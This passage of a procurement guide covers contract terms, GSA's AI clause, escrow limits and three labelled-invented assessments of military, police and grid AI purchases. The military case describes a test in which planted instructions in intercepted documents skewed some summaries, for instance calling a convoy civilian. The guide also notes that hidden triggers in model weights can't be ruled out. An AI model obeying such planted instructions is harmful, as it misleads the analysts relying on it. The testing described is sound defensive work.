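For disputes, the buyer could propose this wording: "The supplier shall continue the service during any dispute, including a dispute about fees or permitted uses. It may suspend only the use in dispute, after 30 days' written notice, unless the law requires it to act sooner." Limiting suspension to the disputed use matters when one contract covers several tiers, because a dispute over using the service for leaflets should not interrupt its use for emergency calls. A contract can't make a supplier defy a government order, but it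 can require the supplier to send the buyer a copy of the order where that is lawful, offer any model the order doesn't cover at the same price, and refund prepaid fees. A right to switch models would have helped during the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

Buyers should use each contractual right once before they depend on it. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends doing this during the pilot by calling the successor model, running the buyer's own tests on the live service and asking for a sample deletion record. A supplier that can't produce a deletion record for a pilot with ten users probably won't be able to produce one for a whole police force.

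### Why escrow works poorly for hosted models

Procurement officers often use software escrow to protect against a supplier's collapse. An independent agent holds a copy of the source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the product. This works for a payroll program because the customer can install the code on an ordinary server.

Most buyers couldn't run a large model's weights even if an escrow agent released them. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to hold them. That requires eight chips of 141 gigabytes each, and every request uses additional memory. The buyer would also need the inference engine, the safety filters and staff who can operate them. Some developers write this software for their cloud partners' own chips, which few other customers could obtain.

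Escrow release conditions normally cover insolvency or the end of support, but the main stoppages of 2026 came from technical faults and government orders. An order that forbids a developer to serve foreign customers would probably also stop an escrow agent from giving them the model weights. Developers have a reason to refuse escrow too, because nobody can recall a leaked copy.

Escrow still makes sense for the integrator's part of the product. The company that wrote the police force's reporting software is more likely to fail than the cloud company it relies on, and the integrator's code, standing instructions and connectors would run on the force's own servers. The deposit should be a complete working build, which the force's IT staff install once a year to check that it runs with a model they can still buy. For a self-hosted model, escrow matters less than a licence that lets the buyer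 keep using its existing copy after the contract ends or the developer is sold.

### Two drafts of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) has written the most detailed public example of such terms, clause 552.239-7001. GSA issued two drafts in 2026, the first on 6 March, a week after the President ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the second on 17 June. The table compares them. The March text is from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June terms are from two law firms' descriptions of the draft, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) and Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026).

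| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI of any kind, supplied or used under GSA's main catalogue of contracts | Large language models that process government data, under any contract GSA administers; common commercial products and incidental functions exempt |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
| Foreign AI | Barred, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of models under US control; incidental foreign components allowed if they bring no foreign control |
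| Other companies in the chain | The contractor answers for every "service provider" | Separate flow-down clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, or signed attestations from them |
| Security incidents | Notice within 72 hours, daily updates, logs kept for 90 days | The same |
| Known breaches of the clause by a supplier | No separate deadline | Notice within 72 hours |
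| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Contractors must "ensure" compliance |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for a neutrality breach | The contractor pays reasonable costs | The same, up to a percentage set by the contracting officer |

The March licence would have prevented suppliers from withdrawing a lawful use midway through a contract. It also barred the system from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", but it didn't require anyone to retrain a model, so refusals learned in training could have continued. Pullin and colleagues counted the licence and the refusal rule among the biggest practical concerns for contractors who rely on commercial AI with built-in safety limits. They report that GSA removed both in June. Letson and colleagues agree that the licence was removed but list the refusal rule among the provisions that stayed.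 A contractor affected by that difference should rely on the clause in its own contract and the contracting officer's written interpretation of it.

For most other buyers, the June licence is the better one to copy, because a supplier can compare a list of uses with its own policy before signing. But the list will omit uses that nobody foresaw. For example, a police force might need the model to search an unfamiliar kind of evidence on the first night of a murder inquiry, so the contract should give the supplier a deadline, such as one working day, for answering requests to add a use.

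The March draft would have made it unlawful to use a French model on a covered contract, while the June draft would only have preferred an American one. The June draft would still have barred companies under an adversary government's control from supplying the core of a system. It would also have exempted contractors from disclosing model weights, source code and trade secrets, so even the US government was not asking for the material needed to put a model in escrow.

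### Objections from sellers and civil-liberties groups

Sellers objected most persuasively to the flow-down rules. A contractor that downloads free model weights has no contract with their developer in which to include a flow-down clause. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called such duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models but welcomed the narrower licence. Pullin and colleagues add that some AI companies in the supply chain may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

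The software trade association BSA asked GSA to replace its undisclosed tests with widely available evaluation methods. Contractors reasonably want to know the standard they must meet, but publishing the whole test would spoil it. A buyer could address both concerns by publishing its scoring rules and a few sample cases while keeping the rest private.

Civil-liberties groups worried instead that officials could use the neutrality rules to put political pressure on suppliers. An executive order of July 2025 requires US agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". In the final clause, GSA cut most references to those principles but kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for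 Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to pressure a vendor, though with less opportunity than under the drafts. Both criticisms apply to buyers elsewhere. A contract that lets the customer reject a model for bias should define bias by a test that the supplier can also run, such as whether the model describes the same offence differently when only the suspect's nationality changes.

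### What the final clause requires

GSA announced the final text of the clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its procurement rules that the agency can make before formal rulemaking. The clause binds contractors whose contracts include it, and it lasts until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a permanent rule. As of October, GSA had not given dates for the formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts. GSA also planned to include it in the 6 November update of the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* by the law firm Wiley.

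The final version of the GSA policy applies only when the government is buying the AI, not when a contractor uses a model internally. It covers AI features in document and productivity software. As Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may now suspend use of a model at any time, without first citing a performance problem. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for removing the system is capped at 25 per cent of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, the agency could recover at most $100,000, so a buyer that expects removal to cost more should budget for the difference.

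GSA dropped the four roles. The duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This rule is sensible for confidentiality but does less to protect the model's integrity, because a developer that never sees the buyer's data could still have trained a hidden trigger into the weights. A buyer concerned about tampering needs a separate term requiring the integrator to disclose the model's lineage and the hash of each version it serves.

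Contractors also don't have to pass down the foreign-control rules for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. This exception doesn't cover models that are merely open-weight, which include most well-known downloadable models, American and Chinese, because their developers keep the training data private.

The final clause is strongest on changes to the model. According to Zava, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to a successor alongside the existing model for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 if it is minor. The contractor must also report any material change that makes answers worse or weakens safeguards within seven days of identifying it, so the agency may learn of a change well after the answers have got worse.

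An exception weakens the rule on successors for anyone who buys through an integrator. If another company controls the retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice of Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement. An agency whose contractor took all five business days to pass that on would have had 54 days left to test the replacement, fix its prompts and reopen any approval. The integrator can't promise more notice than the developer gives, but it can promise to forward the notice the same day and to keep an account through which the buyer can test new models as soon as they come out.

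Two other parts are worth copying almost word for word. The duty to delete data when the contract ends covers "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", including backups, and requires a written record. Many deletion terms mention only files, so a search index built from case records could remain after the contract ends. The March draft's wording on export requires the data to arrive in an open format such as JSON or XML, with enough of its structure for another system to rebuild the links between records.

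The June draft required "eyes off" handling, with technical controls that prevent the supplier's staff from reading government data. This may be hard to combine with the newest models, because Anthropic checks retained data from its strongest models for misuse. A buyer that wants both should ask who reviews flagged requests and get the answer written into the contract.

### Other ready-made terms

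| Document | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-22 | Issued 3 April 2025; applies to tenders since October 2025 | Binds US federal agencies, but not for national security systems; reaches suppliers through their contracts |
| Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act | December 2025 | Orders the Pentagon to write a security framework; reaches suppliers once procurement rules or a contract require it |
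| DORA, Article 30 | Applies since 17 January 2025 | Binds EU financial firms, which must put the terms in their technology contracts |
| EU model contractual AI clauses | Updated March 2025 | Voluntary; bind only the parties that sign them |

M-25-22, a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to forbid suppliers from training commercially available AI on non-public government data without explicit consent. Agencies must also guard against dependence on one supplier by including contract terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. The memorandum sets goals but doesn't provide finished contract wording, some of which GSA's clause supplies. US utilities don't have to follow either document, but they can copy from both.

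Section 1513 is more relevant to defence suppliers. The framework it requires must address risks such as poisoned data, tampering, insider threats and the theft of model weights, and must build on the Pentagon's existing cyber rules for contractors. Congress asked for a progress report by mid-June 2026. A contractor should ask its contracting officer whether the framework has been added to the defence procurement rules. If it hasn't, the contract can state the security measures the buyer needs now and require the supplier to meet the framework within, say, 180 days after it takes effect. The contract should also specify who pays for the upgrade, since neither side can price it in advance.

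DORA's terms are the most useful for a police force or grid operator to copy. Every technology contract of a bank or insurer must name the countries where the supplier provides the service and processes data, and require the supplier to give notice before changing them. It must guarantee the return of data in an accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent, closes or loses the contract. It must also require the supplier to help during an incident, at no extra charge or at a price agreed beforehand. Contracts for critical functions must also include measurable service levels, tested contingency plans, rights of access and audit for the customer and its regulator, and a transition period in which the supplier continues the service while the customer leaves.

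Amazon, Google and Microsoft have prepared contract addenda for financial customers subject to DORA. A water company can ask for the same wording, which is easier to obtain than a new draft because the supplier's lawyers have already approved it. The company should check that the addendum covers the AI service and that the audit rights don't depend on the customer being a regulated bank.

DORA covers technology services in general, so Article 30 has nothing specific on pinned versions, refusals or regression tests. The EU model clauses fill some of that gap. Experts in a network supported by the European Commission drafted them for public bodies, with a full version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for the rest. High-risk systems include several police uses and the safety components of critical infrastructure. The full version has terms on risk management,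 data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy, along with a right to audit. The clauses leave payment, liability and intellectual property to the main contract, so they can't replace it. They also suit a system built for one customer better than a general model shared by thousands of organisations, because the developer of a shared model is unlikely to change its quality controls for one police force.

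### Evidence from outside auditors

Few suppliers will let a utility inspect a data centre, and most utilities wouldn't know what to look for. It is usually more useful to read a specialist's findings, most often in a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm describes a company's security controls. The buyer should ask for a Type 2 report, which covers whether the controls worked over several months, because a Type 1 report covers only their design on one date. The buyer should read the scope first, since a report on a cloud platform may leave out the AI service running on it. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, shows that a company has procedures for AI risk, but not that a given model is accurate or safe.

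For the model, the buyer can request the developer's test report, any evaluation by CAISI, UK AISI or METR, and a list of changes since the tested version. If the public report omits material, the buyer should ask whether the evaluator saw it, as METR saw the material omitted from Anthropic's public report.

Buyers may soon have another source. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should measure, and the commitments behind both dates are voluntary. Until the first reports appear, a tender should give no marks merely for having appointed an auditor. It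 can instead require the supplier to share the report when it exists, and ask these questions:

- Which model versions and which hosted services did the auditor examine?
- Did the auditor test the controls or only read about them?
- What did the company withhold, and could it edit the findings before publication?
- Which faults remain open, and by what date will the company fix them?

### Buyers with little bargaining power

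GSA buys for one of the world's largest customers, and it still accepted "reasonable efforts" on access to successor models. A police force with 300 officers will usually get the supplier's standard terms. It should use what influence it has to ask for things the supplier can easily provide, such as a named contact at night, retirement notices sent to a monitored mailbox, and written confirmation that its uses are permitted. The integrator is often easier to persuade than the developer, because one force may account for a large share of the integrator's business.

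If the supplier rejects an important term, the buyer can reduce its exposure instead. A one-year contract without a minimum spend makes leaving cheaper, and the technical measures in the last column of the first table don't need the supplier's agreement. If neither is enough for a tier 1 or tier 2 use, the buyer should leave that use out of the purchase.

Agencies can get better terms by buying jointly. In October 2026 GSA negotiated a 40 per cent discount on pay-per-use prices for Claude, open to every federal agency with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A small agency could not have obtained that price alone. US state and local bodies, including police departments, can also buy information technology from GSA's catalogue. The March draft of the clause defined "Government" broadly enough to include them, but a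 department should get written confirmation that the final version covers its order.

Police forces in England and Wales have had a joint purchasing company, BlueLight Commercial, since 2020, and EU procurement law lets public bodies and utilities buy together or through a central purchasing body. Privately owned utilities that compete with one another should take advice on competition law before buying together. Any buying group should negotiate terms as well as price. Forty forces that share regression tests, a lawyer and someone to read the retirement notices can insist on terms that none of them could check alone.

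Joint buying can leave neighbouring forces dependent on the same model and the same gateway. If they plan to take each other's emergency calls during an outage, one fault could then affect both the force that needs help and the forces meant to provide it. A joint contract should therefore appoint at least two suppliers that rely on different cloud companies, and the forces should agree who will use which supplier.

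## Three worked assessments: a military staff, a police force and a grid operator

The three purchases below are invented, including the buyers, bids, test results and uptime offered. Each resembles a real deployment from 2025 or 2026, and the laws, guidance and published research are real. Every buyer ranks the use, checks the law, finds out who can obtain the data or stop the service, examines the model, compares uptime and plans a fallback. One approves its purchase, one approves a narrower use, and one rejects the proposal.

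| Invented purchase | Tier | Downtime the buyer can tolerate | Downtime offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence summaries on a classified network | 2 | 8 hours a year, no more than 4 at a time | 4.4 hours a year on average, but one repair may take 20 hours |
| Police reports drafted from body-camera audio | 3 | 72 hours a year, even in one stretch | 8.8 hours a year; longest outage last year, 6 hours |
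| Switching advice in an electricity control room | 1 | 1 hour a year, no more than 15 minutes at a time | 17.5 hours a year; longest outage last year, 3 hours |

### Why a total score can hide a fatal failure

Procurement officers often rate each bid on several criteria and add up the results. Suppose availability, jurisdiction and supply-chain risk count equally, and a supplier needs an average of 6 out of 10. A supplier rated 9, 9 and 0 passes:

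(9 + 9 + 0) ÷ 3 = 6

If the score of zero is for jurisdiction, because a hostile government could read everything the buyer sends, the two scores of nine do not protect the data.

Changing the weights doesn't solve this. If a supplier scores zero on a criterion with weight *w* and 9 on everything else, its total is 9 × (1 − *w*), which falls below 6 only when *w* is more than a third. Three criteria can't each have more than a third of the weight, so a supplier with a fatal failure on at least one of them could always pass. The problem is worse with eight criteria, as in the European Commission's cloud framework. A supplier with a zero on a criterion worth 10 per cent could still total 8.1.

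The buyer should therefore decide which failures no other strength can offset, and test for those before scoring anything. All three buyers use the same list of such failures.

| Pass-or-fail criterion | Who may accept a failure |
|---|---|
| The law allows this supplier for this use | Nobody in the buyer's organisation |
| No government that must not have the data can obtain it | The senior officer responsible for the data, in writing |
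| The model meets the pass mark on the buyer's own cases | Nobody; the buyer can narrow the use and test again |
| Work can resume within the maximum tolerable downtime, using the service or its fallback | The head of the unit that does the work, in writing |
| A person or a separate safeguard can stop a wrong answer before it causes irreversible harm | Nobody |

The right-hand column is there because some failures are matters of judgement. In techUK's *Supply Chain Security in Practice* (2026), a collection of case studies by members of the British technology trade association, the consultancy Axiologik describes a similar rule it introduced for clients. Managers at a suitable level must formally accept any risk above a set threshold before anyone can sign the contract. Axiologik sells this kind of work, so its account of the benefits is not neutral, but the rule adds little work and makes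 clear who took the risk.

Pass-or-fail criteria have drawbacks too. A long list may eliminate every bidder, and a sharp limit can fail a bid offering 99.90 per cent availability while passing one offering 99.91 per cent. The availability criterion above avoids this by testing the service and its fallback together. Weighted scores are still useful for ranking the bids that pass every criterion. In Britain and the EU, the buyer should publish both the criteria and the weights in the tender documents.

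### Intelligence summaries on a classified network

A US joint headquarters wants a language model to summarise incoming intelligence reports. The model would run on the headquarters' own servers, within a classified network cut off from the internet. The nearest real example is Claude Gov, in use since March 2025.

The staff put the use in tier 2. Analysts can catch up after four hours without summaries but not after a day, and a commander who has acted on a wrong summary can only partly undo the result.

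Three companies bid, and two fail the legal check. One product uses Claude, which contractors still have to keep out of Pentagon work. The other uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen fine-tuned by an American integrator. It did best in the staff's early tests and would have led a weighted ranking. But the ban in section 1532 of the 2026 defence act covers AI from China, and the contracting officer won't confirm in writing that fine-tuning takes the model outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterintelligence among the purposes for which the Secretary may waive the ban. An intelligence staff might hope for a waiver but can't grant one itself.

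The remaining bid uses a model licensed from an American developer that has accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" wording. The staff still has to find out which testing rules apply. The same act directs the Pentagon to write a security policy for all its AI systems (section 1512) and a framework for assessing models (section 1533). Section 6603 calls for testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies, and deals with publicly available models in classified environments. These sections give instructions to officials, so the standards may not exist yet. The staff asks its authorizing official which standards are in force and attaches the reply to the file.

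It also asks how long approval will take. Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications. A model on the headquarters' own servers may fall outside that wording, in which case no deadline applies.

No foreign government or supplier can reach the data over a network, so the main risk is that people inside the headquarters see information they are not cleared for. If the search index covers every report, a reader cleared for one operation could ask a question and receive a summary of reports on another. The integrator has to make each search run with the reader's permissions. The staff tests this with 40 questions whose answers lie in files that the test account is not allowed to open, and the model answers none of them.

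For the integrity check, the staff compares the hash of the weights before and after someone carries them across on a disk. It then runs 830 closed reports through the model. Two analysts find that 33 summaries, or 4.0 per cent, leave out or distort an important fact, which is within the limit of 5 per cent. The model refuses to summarise two reports, both about chemical weapons, and the integrator fixes this by changing the standing instructions.

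Some of the source material comes from an adversary, who could plant instructions in a message that he expects the Americans to intercept. The staff adds such instructions to 50 test documents. In three of them, the instructions affect the summary, for example by making the model describe a convoy as civilian. The model has no tools and can't send anything, so the damage is limited to a wrong summary. Every sentence in a summary links to the paragraph it came from so that an analyst can notice errors. The tests can't rule out a hidden trigger in the model.

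The uptime offer allows an average of 4.4 hours of downtime a year, well within the limit of eight, but a single fault could last 20 hours because the integrator has few engineers with the right clearance and one may not arrive until the next day. The headquarters buys a second server and trains its own technicians to switch to it, which takes 25 minutes in the exercise. If both servers fail, analysts read the reports themselves and use keyword search. In a four-hour drill they fall 60 reports behind, so the commander decides in advance which reports can wait.

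**Decision: approved.** The conditions are:

- An analyst opens the source before passing on any statement that could affect the use of force.
- Nobody uses a summary as the only basis for choosing a target.
- The second server stays ready, and the staff repeats the drill every quarter.
- Technicians import security patches every month, because a disconnected system can't fetch them.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

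A Californian city's police department with 180 officers wants a hosted service that turns body-camera audio into a draft report, which the officer then edits and signs. The best-known real product is Axon's Draft One. A small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI for this work, and the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

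The department's proposal covers every report, from lost bicycles to murders. The department can wait three days for the service for any of them, because officers can write reports themselves. The consequences of an error vary by report. A collision report with the wrong street name is easy to correct. If a report wrongly quotes a suspect as saying "I hit him", a prosecutor may charge the suspect before anybody listens to the recording. The department therefore puts reports of minor incidents in tier 3 and reports that may support an arrest or a charge in tier 2.

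No ban excludes the supplier, but state law affects how the product must work. California's *Penal Code section 13663*, in force since January 2026, requires a report written partly or wholly with AI to name each program used and carry a prominent statement that AI helped write it. The officer must sign to confirm the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, together with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed.

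The duty to keep the first draft could have ruled out the best-known product, as its maker, Axon, described it in 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation quoted an Axon manager as saying "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because keeping it would create disclosure problems for customers. Axon may have changed this since, and a department could save the draft itself if the software allows it. A buyer should ask for a demonstration that drafts can be saved. A supplier that scored 9 for uptime, 9 for security and 0 for keeping drafts would average 6, even though every report written with its product could put the department in breach of state law.

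The vendor demonstrates that its product stores the first draft. The department asks the vendor to store later drafts too, because the statute requires the department to keep only the first, and an officer who dislikes that version can generate another from the same audio. If the department has every draft, a defence lawyer can see whether the AI's account changed from one to the next. Under the statute, a draft is not an officer's statement, so an error that the officer removed shouldn't count as a contradiction in the officer's own account.

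The vendor, its cloud host and the model's developer can all handle the audio, which may include victims' names, medical details and immigration status. The Berkeley Criminal Law and Justice Center's *Recommendations for the Use of AI Police Report Technology and CVSA* (2025), a review for Berkeley's police oversight office, warned that Axon could use uploaded data to train its model and could change its data terms at any time. Federal prosecutors could also subpoena recordings from Axon when disclosing them would conflict with a city's own policies, such as those protecting undocumented residents.

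The new statute deals with part of this. A vendor may not share, sell or use the department's data except for the department's own purposes or under a court order. But the vendor may access the data for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement", which it could interpret as permission to train. The department's contract forbids training and requires the vendor to notify the department of any government demand where the law allows it. The police chief accepts in writing the remaining risk of a federal court order. The FBI's rules on criminal justice information also apply, and the responsible state agency confirms the arrangement.

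Published evidence on the benefit is weak. Axon says Draft One halves the time needed to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). But the Berkeley review cites a 2024 experiment by Ian Adams and colleagues in which randomly chosen officers given Draft One did not spend significantly less time on reports than a control group. The review adds that the officers may have needed longer to get used to the software. Anchorage's police also dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). Both results are at least a year and a half old and the models have improved since, so the department should measure for itself whether the software saves time.

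The department also needs to know how often officers catch the AI's mistakes. The Berkeley review distinguishes invented statements from attribution errors, in which the AI attributes one person's words to another. An officer reading quickly may miss an attribution error because the words are on the recording. The department tests the AI on 200 closed incidents, and a sergeant who wasn't involved compares each report with the footage.

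| Invented test of 200 incidents | Reports with a significant error |
|---|---|
| AI draft before review | 14, of which 9 gave words to the wrong person |
| AI draft after the officer's review | 4 |
| Report written without AI | 3 |

The difference between four errors and three is far too small to show which method is worse. The test doesn't justify a general ban on the software, but it shows that signing a report doesn't guarantee its accuracy. The department accepts an error rate of up to 2 per cent for collision reports, but only 0.5 per cent for reports that may put someone in jail. The software and the officers' own reports both exceed the lower limit, so the department starts having a second person check arrest reports against the footage.

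Other forces have set similar limits. The Berkeley Criminal Law and Justice Center found that some used Draft One only for minor incidents without an arrest, and quoted Axon's website as excluding arrests and felonies. It advised its city to wait for more research or to run a pilot with a research institution.

Uptime hardly affects this decision, since the vendor's offer allows for up to 8.8 hours of downtime a year and the department can tolerate 72. During an outage, officers would write reports themselves. The narrower use also helps, because officers who still write every arrest report without AI won't lose the skill.

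**Decision: approved for a narrower use.** Officers may use the service for incidents without an arrest, a serious injury or the use of force. If a minor incident later becomes serious, for instance because someone hurt in a collision dies, the officer writes a new report from the footage without AI. The other conditions are:

- The department runs a six-month pilot in which half the officers, chosen at random, use the service. It ends the contract if they save less than 10 per cent of their writing time.
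- A sergeant compares 30 signed reports a month with the footage.
- Each report records the model version as well as the name of the program.

The statute doesn't require the model version, but the department will need it to find the affected reports if a version turns out to be faulty. EFF found that police in Lafayette couldn't identify their AI-drafted reports in response to a records request, because their policy didn't require a disclosure. A sergeant in Frederick could identify them when the automatic disclosure was switched on. A department that has to correct six weeks of reports will have the same problem as Lafayette unless it can search by version.

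### Advice in an electricity control room

A German regional grid operator receives an offer for an AI assistant that advises its control-room staff. When a line fails, the assistant would read the alarms and measurements, work out how to restore supply, and prepare the switching orders, which an engineer would send with one click. It would also check whether a line was safe to energise, replacing a slower check in the current system. An American vendor would run the assistant in a Frankfurt data centre, with a permanent connection into the control network.

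This is a tier 1 use. A wrong switching order could damage a transformer or put voltage on a line where a crew is working.

#### What the operational-technology principles advise

The most relevant guidance is the voluntary set of principles for AI in operational technology that CISA and its partners, including Germany's federal security agency, published in December 2025. The four principles for operators are to understand AI, consider whether using it makes sense, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail.

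Under the second principle, the operator first decides whether it needs AI at all. The agencies suggest considering an established tool that would do the job before something newer and more complicated. Their hypothetical example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator writes down its targets beforehand, including 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. It also sets limits, such as using no more than 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth and keeping false alarms rare.

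In the document, "safety" means physical safety. Several of its recommendations together come close to requiring that safety functions be independent of AI, though it contains no single rule to that effect. Large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they can invent plausible but false information. Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control, and operators should set thresholds for when it does. They should also add AI failures, and ways to bypass the AI, to their existing safety procedures.

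In a control room, the devices that prevent accidents should work the same way whether the assistant is right, wrong or switched off. A protective relay disconnects a faulty line within a fraction of a second, without input from a model. An interlock blocks a dangerous operation, such as connecting a live line to one that a crew has earthed. An assistant may explain why an interlock has blocked an order, but it should have no means of overriding the interlock.

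The table compares the vendor's offer with this advice.

| Vendor's proposal | Agencies' advice | What the operator could accept |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent connection from the vendor's cloud into the control network | Push data out of the control network, with no standing access inwards | One-way export of the data needed for each task |
| The assistant decides whether a line is safe to energise | Language models should not make safety decisions | Existing interlocks and an engineer decide |
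| The engineer sends prepared orders with one click | Put recommendations through the existing process for approving changes | The engineer reads the advice and enters the steps in the usual system |
| The vendor may train its model on grid measurements | The operator controls how vendors use its data | No training on the operator's data |
| AI features stay on for the life of the contract | The operator can switch AI features off | A switch in the control room, tested every quarter |

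The principle on data explains why it matters whether a model is trained on operational data. A voltage reading is normally of little interest after a few minutes, but traces of it may remain for years in a model trained on it. Network diagrams are useful to an attacker for even longer. The agencies also warn that foreign suppliers, which for a German operator include American ones, may have to follow directions from their own governments that go against the customer's interests.

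#### Why a successful deployment elsewhere is not enough

The vendor's main evidence comes from the California Independent System Operator (ISO), which runs most of that state's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. The ISO piloted an AI service from the American software company OATI in 2025 and now uses it daily. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the ISO receives more than 500 requests a day to take generating equipment out of service and another 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours for each day of outages. Each night, the software goes through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flags anomalies before the analysts start work.

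Khuhro is a senior vice-president of OATI, and his article gives no error rate, uptime figure or count of hours saved. The eight minutes can't be compared with the 40 hours, because people still review the requests. ISO executives Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan did confirm the most important safeguard, writing in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* during the pilot that suggestions would be advisory and operators would keep the final decision. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*, engineers tested each component separately before combining them.

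The results that Khuhro reports are good evidence for a different purchase from the German operator's, because most of them come from checking planned work the night before. A reviewer then has hours to notice a mistake, while the German operator's engineers would have seconds. The OATI system does include a component that monitors critical outages continuously, but it raises alerts and doesn't prepare switching orders.

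The vendor also reports that its assistant agreed with experienced engineers in 380 of 400 past faults. It hasn't said whether any of the other 20 answers were dangerous. Even if none were, a sample of 400 would show with 95 per cent confidence only that dangerous errors occur in less than about 0.75 per cent of cases. At that rate, an operator with 600 switching operations a year could still receive four or five dangerous suggestions annually.

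No law excludes the vendor. NIS2 would impose duties, and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems probably would too because of the line check, but neither forbids the purchase.

A North American operator would have to consult the NERC Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which are mandatory for the main power grid. A blog post on Energy Central points out that nearly all these standards were written before generative AI became important, and that they neither allow nor forbid it. FERC, the US energy regulator, has since approved changes for virtualization, which lets one physical machine run several simulated computers. The changes, which took effect on 26 May 2026, make it easier to run modern software securely, but an operator still has to judge how much risk an AI connection would add.

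The vendor promises 99.9 per cent uptime for its service and the same for the connection. Together these allow 17.5 hours of downtime a year, but a tier 1 use can tolerate only one hour. This alone wouldn't have ruled out the purchase, because engineers could start restoring supply at once with their existing tools.

**The grid operator refuses the offer as proposed** because it fails the last pass-or-fail criterion, which no discount or uptime promise can offset. The assistant would replace the check that is supposed to catch its mistakes, and an engineer under pressure can't verify a whole switching sequence before clicking.

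The operator invites the vendor to propose a night-time review of planned outages, similar to the Californian one. This would be a tier 3 use, with data leaving the control network in one direction only. Local hosting would also reduce the jurisdiction risk. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a US national laboratory's alarm tool that uses a model hosted on its own premises. European vendors are also entering the market, and Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an assistant that runs a utility's analysis tools and briefs its operators.

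A new proposal would also have to let the operator reconstruct each recommendation. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes most utilities couldn't establish what an AI system had read, what it did and why. The agencies recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs, with times, under an identity that distinguishes it from any person or ordinary machine.

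The vendor also has to report how many false alarms the software raises for each real problem it finds. Suppose 5 of 500 outage requests conflict with each other, and the software finds all five but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Reviewers would get about 30 flags, about 25 of them false. They might accept that at night, when they have time to check, but in a control room during a storm they would soon start ignoring the flags.

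### The decision record and what reopens it

The record should fit on one page, so that a new manager can see what the organisation approved without reading the whole file. The police department's record follows.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved for a narrower use on 1 December 2026; expires 30 November 2027 |
| Approved use | Drafting reports of incidents without an arrest, serious injury or use of force |
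| Refused uses | All other reports; revisit only after a new test |
| Tier | 3: three days without the service; errors correctable if the officer checks the draft |
| Service | Vendor, cloud host, model developer and exact model version, each by name |
| Legal checks | Drafts, disclosure and audit trail demonstrated on 12 November; state agency's confirmation attached |
| Who can obtain the data | Vendor, cloud host and developer; US courts and federal authorities through them |
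| Evidence on the model | 4 significant errors in 200 signed reports; hidden triggers not ruled out |
| Downtime | 72 hours a year tolerable; 8.8 offered |
| Fallback | Officers write reports themselves; last exercise 20 November |
| Conditions | Random pilot, monthly check of 30 reports, version recorded in every report |
| Accepted risk | Disclosure under a federal court order; accepted by the police chief |
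| Next review | 1 June 2027, or on any event in the table below |

The buyer should name someone to watch for each event that could make the decision out of date, and settle beforehand whether the service keeps running during the review.

| Event | How the buyer finds out | What to repeat | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
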